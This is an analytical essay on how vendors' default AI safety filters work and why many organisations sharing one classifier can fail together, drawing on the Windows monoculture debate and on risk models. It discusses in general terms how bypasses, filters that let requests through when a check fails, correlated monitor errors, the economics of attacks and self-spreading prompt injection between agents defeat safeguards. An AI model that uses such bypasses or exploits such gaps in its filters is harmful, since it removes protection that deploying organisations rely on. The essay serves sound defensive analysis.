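# Shared Default Settings for AI Safety Filters and the Risk of Simultaneous Failure

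## What AI filter defaults are and how they could fail together

An AI filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. For example, a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot can rent a language model from a cloud company, which will also offer a filter for it. The filter's default configuration is the group of settings that the vendor chose and that apply unless the customer changes them.

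Many organisations can end up relying on the same few filters this way. This raises a worry about monoculture, a population of systems that share a component and therefore its flaws. If a harmful request gets past the filter at the bank, it may also get past the same filter at a hospital and a school. An update that makes the filter too strict could stop legitimate work at all three at once. How likely these failures are depends a good deal on how the filters work.

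### The parts of a filter

The core of a filter is a classifier, a model trained to recognise particular kinds of content. Microsoft runs both prompts and completions (the AI's responses) through an ensemble of classifiers working alongside each other. These check for categories such as hate or violence, and for most categories they grade the text's severity as safe, low, medium or high. Describing a group of people as inferior counts as medium on the hate scale, and calling for violence against them counts as high.

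The threshold is the lowest grade at which the filter acts. With a threshold of medium, the filter stops text graded medium or high and lets the rest through.

Some parts of a filter need no classifier. A blocklist, for example, contains words or phrases that the filter matches exactly. *Create your guardrail*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a company listing its competitors' names.

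The customer also chooses where the filter checks content. Microsoft offers four checkpoints: the user's input, the final output, and, only for agents, what the agent is about to send to a tool and what the tool sends back. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay. Finally, the customer chooses whether the filter blocks the content or lets it pass with a warning.

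Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from several developers. When someone types a question, the filter checks it against all of its policies in parallel, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If any policy blocks the question, the user gets a message the bank prepared in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's output. If the question passes, the filter checks the model's answer in the same way, then passes it on unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the prepared message.

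Vendors can use the same setting name to mean different things. At Microsoft, "low" is the strictest threshold, because the filter acts on anything of low severity or worse. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" is the weakest filter strength, and it stops only content that the classifier is highly confident is harmful. Google's filter, unlike Microsoft's, grades content by how likely it is to be unsafe rather than by how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, though many readers would find the second more severe.

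| | Microsoft Foundry | Google Gemini API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grade measures | Severity of the content | Probability that the content is unsafe | Confidence that the content is harmful |
| Strictest setting | Low | Block most | High |
| Middle setting | Medium | Block some | Medium |
| Loosest setting that still blocks | High | Block few | Low |

### What applies when a customer changes nothing

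Microsoft assigns a default filter, Microsoft.DefaultV2, to models on Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building on AI models. The filter blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity and above, in prompts and in completions. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and completions for known copyrighted text and for code from public repositories. Customers cannot edit this filter, but they can build their own, using a form that opens with the default controls already in place. Microsoft also lists an optional control that detects indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document it will read.

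Google made nearly the opposite choice for Gemini 2.5 and later models, leaving filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks off unless a developer turns them on. Google cites the models' "inherent safety" as its reason. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, lists other protections that always stay on. These guard against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and stop responses from exposing sensitive personal data such as account numbers. Customers who keep the default settings therefore all rely on these fixed protections and Gemini's own training, just as Microsoft's customers share a filter.

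On Bedrock, "default" can mean either what happens when a customer sets up nothing or what an administrator imposes on all of an organisation's accounts. If a customer sets up nothing, no guardrail runs. A customer can apply one by naming its ID and version in a request, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The option for administrators to impose one on all accounts became generally available with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Without either, the model may still refuse because of its training, and AWS monitors the service for abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may block images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and for certain models it keeps traffic for up to 30 days for automated offline checks. This monitoring is different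 from a filter that stops a bad answer before the user sees it.

A customer who does create a guardrail in the AWS console, a web control panel, meets the other kind of default. Turbot, which sells cloud-management software, reports in *Control* that the console's "Default settings" are medium strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, and high strength for prompt attacks. This account is second-hand, though Turbot has a reason to get it right because its product compares customers' guardrails with this baseline. AWS's instructions in *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* have the customer choose a level from None to High for each category but don't name a starting level. In *AI safety controls at scale with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a walkthrough from about spring 2025, AWS employee Salinas switched on both the harmful-content and prompt-attack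 filters by hand. The console may have changed since then.

An organisation that keeps the default settings has a working filter set to medium on Foundry, but no adjustable filter in place on Gemini or Bedrock.

### Settings, classifier and service

Two organisations that keep Microsoft.DefaultV2 share the same settings, the classifiers that grade their text, and the Microsoft service that runs those classifiers. If one of them picks a stricter threshold, its settings change, but the same classifiers still grade its text. Google explicitly distinguishes between "safety settings", which the customer writes into an app, and "safety filters", which are the classifiers on Google's servers.

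An interface that AWS launched in June 2026 further separates scoring from policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns numeric scores and lets each customer decide what score is too high and what to do about it. Customers could therefore apply different policies to the same score.

A filter blocks an input when the classifier's grade for it, *s*, is at or above the customer's threshold, *t* (*s* ≥ *t*). A harmful input graded below every customer's threshold therefore gets past all of them. A customer with a looser (higher) threshold also misses everything that a stricter customer misses, so setting different thresholds only makes a difference for harmful inputs whose grades fall between them.

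On Bedrock, for instance, a filter set to medium strength lets through content that the classifier marks as harmful with low confidence, while a filter set to high strength blocks it. Content that the classifier rates as harmless passes at every strength, though a blocklist or a rule against a particular topic might still catch it. Customers who add such controls gain protection that a new threshold alone cannot provide.

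Customers also share any weakness in the classifier. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories on eight languages, and it warns that quality might vary in others. If the classifiers do miss more in another language, they miss more for every customer, though a stricter threshold may catch some of what they miss. Customers share updates too. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, and customers receive the new versions automatically. This is an advantage when an update fixes a weakness, but a bad update would also reach customers automatically.

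Some organisations share a filter because they use another company's product that includes it. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, sells businesses a gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work*, the gateway's guardrails run on Amazon's Bedrock filter whichever model the customer picks. The content-safety template in Redpanda's *Create a Guardrail* starts at high strength, stricter than the medium setting that Turbot reports for the AWS console, but Amazon supplies the classifiers in both cases. Infor, which sells business software, also passes Bedrock's filter on to its customers, who turn it on by setting a single field to true, according to Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*. A count of shared filters based only on which model each organisation uses would miss cases like these.

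### Three ways to fail at the same time

A bypass is an input, or a type of input, that a filter should block but does not. If a classifier has a blind spot, the same bypass can work at every organisation that relies on that classifier. A gap in shared settings, such as a check that nobody switched on, can have the same effect. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful inputs. If their misses are independent, a harmful input that gets past one has a 5% chance of getting past the other. If the filters are identical, it is certain to get past both. A chance noticeably above 5% would indicate correlated failure, meaning that the filters fail together more often than they would if their misses were independent. A blind spot can go unnoticed at every customer for months, and it causes harm only when somebody finds and uses it, perhaps at one organisation after another.

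In a wave of false blocks, by contrast, the filter stops legitimate inputs or outputs, for example because of a classifier update or a new default that is too strict. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* mentions police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes from crisis interventions, and moderators reviewing users' reports as people who might run into refusals. If a shared classifier became more sensitive overnight, people like these would probably notice within hours, at many organisations at once.

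The remaining kind of failure is an outage, in which the vendor's service goes down or becomes too slow to answer in time. An outage can affect customers at the same time even if their settings differ, because they depend on the same service. When a check doesn't complete, a system that fails open lets the request through unfiltered, while one that fails closed rejects it.

Some filters fail open, letting requests through unfiltered, while others fail closed and block them. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* as it stood in October 2024, a request to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, would still complete if the filter was down or too slow. The response carried an error message showing that no filtering had taken place, but this helps only if a developer has written code to check for it. Redpanda's gateway fails closed, so trouble at Amazon could stop a chatbot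 behind it even while the OpenAI model that powers the chatbot runs normally. An outage in a shared filter would leave many organisations' chatbots running without protection at the same time if the filter fails open, or stop them if it fails closed. A short gap in filtering may be better than a stoppage for a homework helper, but probably not for an agent that can move money.

### Diversity between deployments, and layering

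Two remedies are easy to confuse. Diversity between deployments means that different organisations use filters that fail on different inputs. Layering means that one organisation puts several filters around the same model.

Layering filters can protect an organisation if the layers miss different things. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes three guardrails, one for the whole organisation, one for the account and one for the individual request. All three apply, and the strictest control takes effect. This helps when a team carelessly loosens its own settings. But AWS supplies the classifiers for all three, so harmful text that they misclassify as harmless can pass every layer.

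Combining filters from two vendors might protect an organisation better, but if every organisation bought the same two, a bypass that beat both would still work everywhere. Diversity between deployments, such as a bank using one vendor's filter and a hospital using another's, doesn't make either filter stronger. It does make it more likely that whatever gets past one will be stopped by the other.

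### The argument in five claims

The case for worrying about shared defaults is a chain:

1. Organisations keep the default settings.
2. Organisations that customise their filters end up with copies that are still similar.
3. Similar filters fail on the same inputs.
4. Those failures arrive together and do more harm because they do.
5. Diversity between deployments would reduce that harm at a bearable cost.

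The claims about keeping defaults and about customised copies concern people's behaviour. Vendors' documentation cannot settle either claim, because it shows the settings customers start with but not how many customers keep them. The argument does not rest entirely on these claims, because organisations that share a classifier can have the same blind spots however much they adjust their thresholds.

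Filters with the same classifier, settings and checkpoints fail on the same inputs. It is much harder to tell whether classifiers that different companies built separately fail on the same inputs too, and the value of switching vendors depends on the answer.

Correlation between filter failures does not by itself raise the average number of failures. Suppose a hundred organisations each use a filter that misses 5% of harmful inputs, and the same harmful input is sent to all of them. On average it gets past five filters, whether the filters are identical or unrelated. If they are identical, it gets past all hundred one time in twenty and otherwise gets past none. Shared filters are therefore worse only if a hundred simultaneous failures do more than twenty times the damage of five, or if attackers can search for an input that gets past every filter.

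Somebody has to build, test and maintain each additional filter. An organisation that gives up a popular filter for variety may also get one that misses more harmful content.

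## Arguments from software security for and against uniform systems

Computer-security specialists were arguing about monoculture, the reliance on a single system, long before anyone sold AI filters. In the early 2000s nearly every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows, and there were repeated outbreaks of worms, programs that copy themselves between computers. The Blaster worm of August 2003 infected more than 1.4 million systems in under a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A couple of biologists had already made the comparison with disease, warning in a 2002 letter to a medical publication that reliance on one operating system raised the risk of contagion, according to ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004).

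The dispute relied mostly on argument and analogy, with few measurements. It helps identify what would have to be true for shared AI filters to be dangerous, but it can't show how often they fail together.

### The 2003 case against Windows

The best-known argument against uniform systems is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Seven security specialists wrote the report, and a trade association critical of Microsoft published it. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job the day after it came out. His employer, the security company @Stake, did business with Microsoft, though both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in his departure.

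The argument against uniform systems begins with market share. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so a flaw in Windows was a flaw in nearly every home computer. An attacker who wants to harm a whole society can either hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or start an attack that spreads by itself from machine to machine, which Geer and colleagues called a cascade failure. A government can locate and guard its unique targets, but it can't guard every home computer, and home users are the people least able to protect themselves. Geer and colleagues argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread so quickly because they required almost no guesswork about the next machine.

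A spare computer is a good defence against random breakdowns, but if it has the same flaw as the first, the same attack will take down both. Geer and colleagues concluded that the only protection against such an attack was to use machines with different flaws.

They also criticized Windows itself. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, based on four to six times as much code and the assumption that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. This is a rough rule of thumb, and it concerns how well Microsoft built Windows rather than how many people used it. Repairs were also slow to take effect. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old.

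A well-built product that its maker could repair quickly might therefore be a much safer monoculture than Windows was. Geer seems to have doubted this. He told a reporter that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad", according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to offer Office on Linux and Mac computers, so that customers could leave Windows without losing their documents. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They saw little point in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because they thought this would only leave two monopolies.

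A similar cap for AI filters might bar any one vendor's classifier from protecting more than half of a country's hospitals. The cap would have to count classifiers rather than brand names, because resellers such as Redpanda may sell the same classifier under a different name.

### The replies

Some critics doubted that there was a monoculture at all. Dave Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned what "essentially the same software" means when Windows and Linux each come in many versions and configurations. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, pointed to his own computer, whose mix of patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software few other machines would match. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that a monoculture only needs enough machines with a common vulnerability to pass a critical threshold,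 even if the machines aren't identical.

Geer's definition suits AI filters better than Ranum's because customers with different settings can still share a classifier's blind spots. But Geer gave no figure for the threshold and admitted that people might notice it only after crossing it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the related question of what it means to call AI models a monoculture because their outputs so often agree.

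The other main objection was cost, which Aucsmith raised in a short exchange with Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). Geer wrote that attacks spread most easily when all platforms are exactly alike, because the attacking program has no decisions to make and only has to find the next machine. Aucsmith answered that diversity costs money, since a company with two kinds of computer has to buy, maintain and write software for both. He pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets rather than fly as many types of aircraft as they can in case a design defect grounds one of them.

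The airline example shows what makes sense for one airline, but passengers as a group are still better off if different airlines fly different aircraft, because a defect then grounds only some of the planes. *Risks of Monoculture* describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which the internet as a whole would be safer with more variety but each buyer has good reasons to choose what everyone else has. Slammer disrupted Continental Airlines' operations in 2003. The airline's director of information security, Andre Gold, then considered moving away from Windows but decided that specialised staff for each kind of system would cost too much, according to eWEEK's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

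Replacing an AI filter is probably cheaper than replacing an operating system. A filter takes in text and returns a classification, and a company's other software doesn't run on top of it. The company would still have to choose new thresholds and check that the new filter doesn't block too much legitimate work.

Aucsmith also offered some reassurance by comparing computers to living things, which share the same basic chemistry but have varied defences against disease. He thought computers similarly had standard interfaces but varied antivirus programs and firewalls. This reassurance doesn't apply to organisations that all use the same AI filter, because the filter is itself the kind of defence that Aucsmith expected to vary.

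Other critics agreed that uniform systems were risky but doubted that diversity was the solution. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst quoted by InternetNews, argued that a company with several operating systems takes on the security problems of all of them. Whittaker (2003), in *No clear answers on monoculture issues*, agreed that a single attack on every machine should be avoided, but thought it naive to treat monoculture as the main problem and eliminating it as the solution. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, warned against borrowing ideas from engineers who protect machines against random faults. An intelligent attacker can beat two different systems with roughly twice the effort of beating one, and the defender pays roughly twice as much to run both.

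Cowan considered a single defender. If a bank and a hospital use different filters, each pays for only one, but an attacker who wants to get into both has to beat two. Whether the extra work deters an attacker depends on what a successful attack is worth.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued in a 2004 conference debate with Geer that modest diversity would achieve very little. Slammer had infected less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic disrupted the network for everybody. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports Charney's argument that if so few machines could do so much harm, the world would need millions of different operating systems rather than two. Ed Felten, a computer scientist in the audience, agreed with both speakers, writing in CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a Princeton University blog post,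 that monoculture was dangerous but its critics had no compelling remedy.

Charney's point about Slammer is weaker for AI filters. Slammer hurt computers it never infected because they shared a network with infected ones, but a bypass at the bank does not affect a hospital whose filter would have stopped it. If half of all hospitals had a filter that caught the bypass, those hospitals would be protected, so even a split between two vendors would help.

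### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, told eWEEK three years later that the risk had probably grown. By 2010 he was less sure of the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still considered monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the case against it.

One argument is that computers with the same operating system already differ a good deal. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers, at most 1% of the more than a billion it could have reached. Schneier argues that the rest had updated antivirus software, sat behind different firewalls, or differed in some other way that happened to protect them.

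This is only partly true of AI filters. When organisations rely on the same hosted classifier, the vendor updates it for them, so they generally can't fall behind on updates in different ways, as Windows users could. But the rest of each organisation's system still differs. If a harmful request gets past the filter at both the bank and the school, the bank's model might still refuse it while the school's model answers it. Such differences can reduce the harm from a bypass even though the filter has failed in both places.

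Schneier also thought the original argument played down the cost of diversity. Running two operating systems costs almost twice as much as running one, since some expertise overlaps. But one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. This may be the best reason for a small organisation to keep a vendor's default filter. A charity with no security staff would probably do worse if it designed its own.

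This argument holds only if the vendor chose the default for security. On Gemini and Bedrock, no adjustable filter runs by default, so a customer who changes nothing gets no expert configuration of those filters.

Schneier's remaining objection is that two variants are little better than one. South American potato crops are resilient because they include hundreds of varieties, but no company can run hundreds of operating systems. Each new system also gives attackers another way in, because a network is usually only as secure as its weakest part.

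How far this applies to filters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to steal money through the bank's AI agent has to get past the bank's filter, so a weaker filter at a school doesn't help. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can try any chatbot that might provide them. Suppose ten organisations use ten different filters, each of which independently misses 5% of harmful requests. The chance that a given request gets past at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten organisations used the same filter, the chance would be 5%. Using different filters helps against an attacker who needs to succeed in many places, but it can help an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

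### Three kinds of attack

The US Air Force decided that its new desktop computers should run almost exactly the same software. In October 2007, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, brought experts together to consider the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports their findings, which depend on distinguishing three kinds of attack.

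| Kind of attack | What it exploits | What uniformity does | Closest equivalent for an AI filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how somebody set up the system | Helps, if experts prepare the shared setup | A check that nobody switched on |
| Technology | An error in the software's design or code | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | A blind spot in the classifier |
| Trust | One machine's misplaced trust in another | May help, because variety gives attackers more ways in | An agent that acts on another agent's output without checking it |

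Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because setting up a computer securely is hard. Experts can carefully design one setup and then copy it, whereas if every machine is different, some will almost certainly have mistakes. Uniformity makes technology attacks worse because every copy of the software contains the same error.

Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines inside an organisation tend to trust each other more than they trust outsiders. An attacker who takes over one machine can use it to reach the rest, and if the machines are all different, the attacker can pick whichever is easiest to break into. The same could happen at a company whose AI agents have different filters but accept each other's messages without question. The experts recommended limiting how much the machines trust each other, which would be sensible for agents too.

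The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops because the participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they acknowledged that they had no data to confirm this. They also expected that once configuration mistakes became rare, attackers would turn to flaws in the software itself, where a monoculture is weakest. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) drew the same conclusion for a wider audience, calling a monoculture a sensible defence as long as automated diversity goes with it.

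Whether a shared default makes AI filters safer depends a good deal on why they fail. A well-chosen default that every customer keeps would help if harmful content mostly gets through because customers forgot a check or set a threshold too loosely. If the classifier's misjudgments are the main cause, though, keeping the same default would leave every customer open to the same bypass. The mix of causes could also change, because attackers have more reason to study the classifier as the defaults improve.

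### One product, many different copies

Automated diversity, also called artificial diversity, makes each copy of a product different while trying to keep the advantages of a single product. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed it in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), six years before the row over Windows. They noticed that many details of a program are arbitrary, such as where it keeps its data in memory. Manufacturers make these details the same in every copy for no particular reason, and attackers exploit that sameness.

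Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on an attack called a buffer overflow. The attacker sends a program more input than it has room for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. There it can overwrite the address that tells the program what to run next, which gives the attacker control. The attacker needs to know how far away that address is. Forrest and colleagues modified a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, to insert between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding into larger blocks of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed. The two programs they timed ran about as fast as before.

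In 2006, Microsoft announced a related technique for Windows Vista called address space layout randomisation. It places key areas of memory at unpredictable positions, so an attack that depends on finding something at a particular address will usually fail. Geer told eWEEK that he saw this as vindication.

The protection works only with some probability. On some older Linux systems, an area of memory could start in only 256 places, few enough for an attacker to keep guessing. Schneider reported that the protection often turns a takeover into a crash, which doesn't help much if the system has to stay running. The protection also fails if the attacker learns the secret layout. *N-Variant Systems* describes an approach that needs no secrets. It runs several variants of a program together, built so that an attack that works on one can't work on another.

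The equivalent for an AI filter might be to give each customer a slightly different version of the classifier. The vendor could train each version from a different random starting point, or on a different sample of examples, and keep the versions that classify ordinary content the same way. Randomising only the thresholds would reduce the risk of simultaneous failure much less, because every customer would still have the same classifier.

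It isn't clear that this would work. A manufacturer can shuffle the position of data in memory without changing what a program does, and buffer overflow attacks depend on those positions. In a classifier, what an attack exploits is harder to separate from what the classifier needs to do its job. Some bypasses may depend on quirks of one trained version and might fail against the others. Other bypasses may exist because the training examples contained too little of some language or subject, and every version would then have the same gap. That would be closer to a flaw in a shared internet standard, which randomised copies don't protect against either.

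The experiments on memory layout don't answer this question. A direct test would be to train many versions of one classifier, find bypasses for one of them, and count how many also work on the others. The test would also have to compare false blocks, because a version that protects the hospital by blocking its doctors' notes is no improvement. Comparing the answers of several versions, much as *N-Variant Systems* proposes, would help only if the versions made different mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* raises a similar concern that when several AI agents run on the same underlying model, their agreement may be very weak evidence that they are right.

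### Spread and repair

The biggest difference between AI filters and the Windows computers of 2003 is how an attack spreads. A worm uses each computer it infects to attack others, but a chatbot that has been bypassed doesn't attack other chatbots. If someone gets a bank's chatbot to answer a question it should have refused, a person still has to try the bypass on a hospital's chatbot, or publish it so that others can. This can happen quickly, since one script can send the same request to a thousand chatbots, but it takes effort by attackers at every step.

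The 2003 argument relied on cascades to turn a shared flaw into a national danger, so it is considerably weaker when applied to AI safety filters. AI agents might be an exception. A message containing hidden instructions to forward it could spread from agent to agent, much like a worm, if the agents all used the same filter and it failed to detect those instructions.

The vendor delivers a bad update directly, so it doesn't have to spread from one system to another. In this respect a hosted filter may be more fragile than Windows was in 2003, when many users put off installing updates. Their delay left them open to the Slammer worm, but it would also have protected some of them from a faulty patch.

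The same arrangement delivers good repairs much faster, which is probably the strongest argument for shared filters. A vendor that corrects its hosted classifier protects every customer at once, including those with no security staff. Organisations that run their own copy of a filter have to install the correction themselves. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis also treated uniformity as an advantage in *Application Communities*. They proposed that identical copies of a program watch for attacks and warn each other, so that an attack on one copy helps protect the rest.

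A filter vendor with thousands of customers could do something similar, provided that somebody notices the bypass. A bypass is harder to notice than a crash, because a classifier that misses a harmful request records it as acceptable and logs no error. The vendor may find out only when a customer complains or a researcher reports it. Geer made a related point in 2004. All the global virus outbreaks up to then had used publicly known flaws, but he worried more about flaws that only attackers knew about, because nobody could patch them.

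## Mathematical models of shared failure

The people who argued about Windows had few measurements. A mathematical model can show what would follow if organisations' filters failed together, and how much the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured yet, but it can't supply the missing measurements.

### A thousand organisations

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run an AI filter that has a 1% chance of failing badly each year, perhaps because someone exploits a bypass or the vendor releases a bad update. On average, 10 organisations will have a failure a year, whether their filters are unrelated or identical.

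The two cases differ in how much the number of failures varies from year to year. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so most years will have between 7 and 13 failures, and a year with more than 20 will be very rare. If all 1,000 organisations share one filter, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 failures in the remaining year, which gives a standard deviation of about 100.

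Most real arrangements would fall in between. If *n* organisations each have a probability *p* of failure, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In this example of a thousand organisations, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, from about 3 to about 10. Such a correlation would be hard to notice when comparing two organisations, because it means that when one organisation's filter fails, the chance that the other's fails in the same year rises only from 1% to about 2%.

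A bank that cares only about its own filter has no reason to worry about the spread, because its chance of failure is 1% either way. It should worry if it would need outside help, since a security firm that can rescue ten clients at once probably can't rescue a thousand. An insurer should worry more. If it pays $100,000 per failure, it expects to pay $1 million a year in both cases. With independent filters it would hardly ever pay more than $2 million, but with a shared filter it would pay $100 million in one year out of a hundred. A health ministry has a similar problem, because patients can go elsewhere when one hospital's systems stop, but not when every hospital's systems stop.

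Whether a shared filter is worse for society as a whole depends on how the damage adds up. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, a shared filter leads to about 90 times as much damage on average as a thousand unrelated filters. But the shared filter is far safer against someone who needs only one chatbot to fail, because the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1% with the shared filter and over 99.9% with the unrelated ones.

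### Risk that averages out and risk that does not

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a more general version of this comparison. It is about AI agents that run on the same underlying model, but the same algebra applies to organisations that share a filter.

They split the harm to each organisation into two parts:

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ

Here *L*ₖ is the harm to organisation *k*, and *ξ*ₖ is its own bad luck, independent of everyone else's. *J* is a common shock that equals *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero, and *a*ₖ measures how exposed the organisation is to it. As the number of organisations grows, their individual bad luck averages out to a predictable level, *μ*. The common shock doesn't average out, because it hits everyone in the same year.

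Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. They prove that when average exposure is 1 and *p* is at most 5%, the expected shortfall for the worst 5% approaches *Mp*/0.05 + *μ* as the population grows.

In the shared filter example, a common shock has a 1% probability and affects every organisation, and no organisation fails on its own. In the worst 5% of years, an average of 20% of organisations fail, or 200 out of 1,000. With independent filters, the average is about 17 out of 1,000. With a million organisations, it would fall to barely above 1% for independent filters but remain at 20% for the shared filter.

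A similar limit applies to several AI monitors watching the same thing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors leaves 37% of the error variance of a single one. A hundred monitors leave about 31%, and adding more cannot reduce it below 30%.

Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameter values to illustrate the theorems and did not measure real ones, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Their model gives a good reason to look for common shocks, but a regulator couldn't use it to work out how often a shared filter will fail or how much harm the failures will do.

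Nagaraj and Lee also found that using different models may not remove every common shock. Agents that copy each other more under pressure can fail together even if each runs on a different model, though Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents behave this way. Such copying matters less for filters, which don't usually consult each other, than for the agents behind them.

### When an attack pays

Unlike a bad update, which causes failures at random, an attacker chooses a target. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) considers thieves who could use a single flaw in a widely installed product to rob many organisations. Similarly, an attacker could use a single flaw in a widely used safety filter against many of the systems that rely on it.

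Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a bypass for a filter costs an attacker $50,000 to find and earns $1,000 from each organisation that uses the filter. If the 1,000 organisations are split into *k* equal groups, each with a different filter, one bypass earns $1,000,000/*k*, so the attack is profitable as long as *k* is below 20.

| Arrangement | Cost of each bypass | Earnings from each bypass | Attacker's total profit | Organisations breached |
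|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared filter | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | 1,000 |
| Two vendors | $50,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 vendors | $50,000 | $40,000 | None | 0 |
| 1,000 home-made filters | $500 | $1,000 | $500,000 | 1,000 |

Moving from one vendor to two barely helps, much as Schneier said of two operating systems. The attacker still gets into every organisation and makes only 5% less. With 25 vendors, an attacker would lose $10,000 on each bypass, so one who only wants money wouldn't attack.

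Going further and having every organisation build its own filter would make matters worse if those filters were easy to bypass. If each bypass cost $500, attacks would be profitable again and all 1,000 organisations would be exposed. The attacker would make less than from a single shared filter, but people who could never have raised $50,000 could now afford to attack. A shared filter that cost more than $1 million to bypass would protect everyone better than either arrangement.

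Diversity helps only if the separate filters remain reasonably strong. Suppose the organisations have a fixed sum to spend on filters, and an attacker's cost of bypassing a filter is proportional to what was spent on it. Dividing the money equally among *k* filters divides both the attacker's cost and earnings per bypass by *k*, so whether the attack pays doesn't depend on *k*.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the cost in advance, always finds a bypass after paying, and uses it on every customer before the vendor reacts. If the vendor stopped the bypass after 40 customers, the attacker would earn only $40,000, and even a filter shared by everyone wouldn't be worth attacking. Fast repairs could therefore deter an attack as effectively as having 25 vendors.

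Another assumption is that a bypass for one filter doesn't work on any other. With 25 vendors, a bypass that also beat half of the other filters would earn $520,000, making the attack very profitable. The vendors' customer groups also have to be roughly equal in size. At these prices, any filter with more than 50 customers is worth attacking, so if one of the 25 vendors had 600 customers, all 600 would be at risk. To deter this attacker, market share would have to be capped at 5%, far below the 50% that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems.

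Some attackers aren't after money. A hostile government might value disrupting each organisation at the equivalent of $10,000, in which case it would take 200 equal groups to make the attack not worthwhile. Nagaraj and Lee allow for such differences in a model where the attacker chooses between a shared system, where the harm grows with the number of users, and a single outside target. In their illustration, an attacker who wants profit and fears punishment switches to the shared system once it has 36 users, while a saboteur switches at five.

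Nagaraj and Lee also argue that attackers will try harder as a shared system grows, so each new user adds to the danger for everyone else. In the example, a filter becomes worth attacking when it gains its 51st customer. That customer puts the other 50 at risk but has no reason to consider that risk when choosing a vendor. They suggest caps on reliance on a shared system, or charges that rise as reliance grows.

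Using two vendors helps much more against accidents than against this attacker. If each vendor has an independent 1% chance of a disastrous update, moving from one vendor to two cuts the chance that all 1,000 organisations fail in the same year from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It also roughly doubles the chance that at least half of them fail, to 2%. An insurer or a health ministry might gladly accept that trade-off.

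### A better tool for each and a worse result for all

An organisation may choose a popular filter because it is better than the others. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that the overall result can get worse when everyone chooses the more accurate tool, even without a sudden failure.

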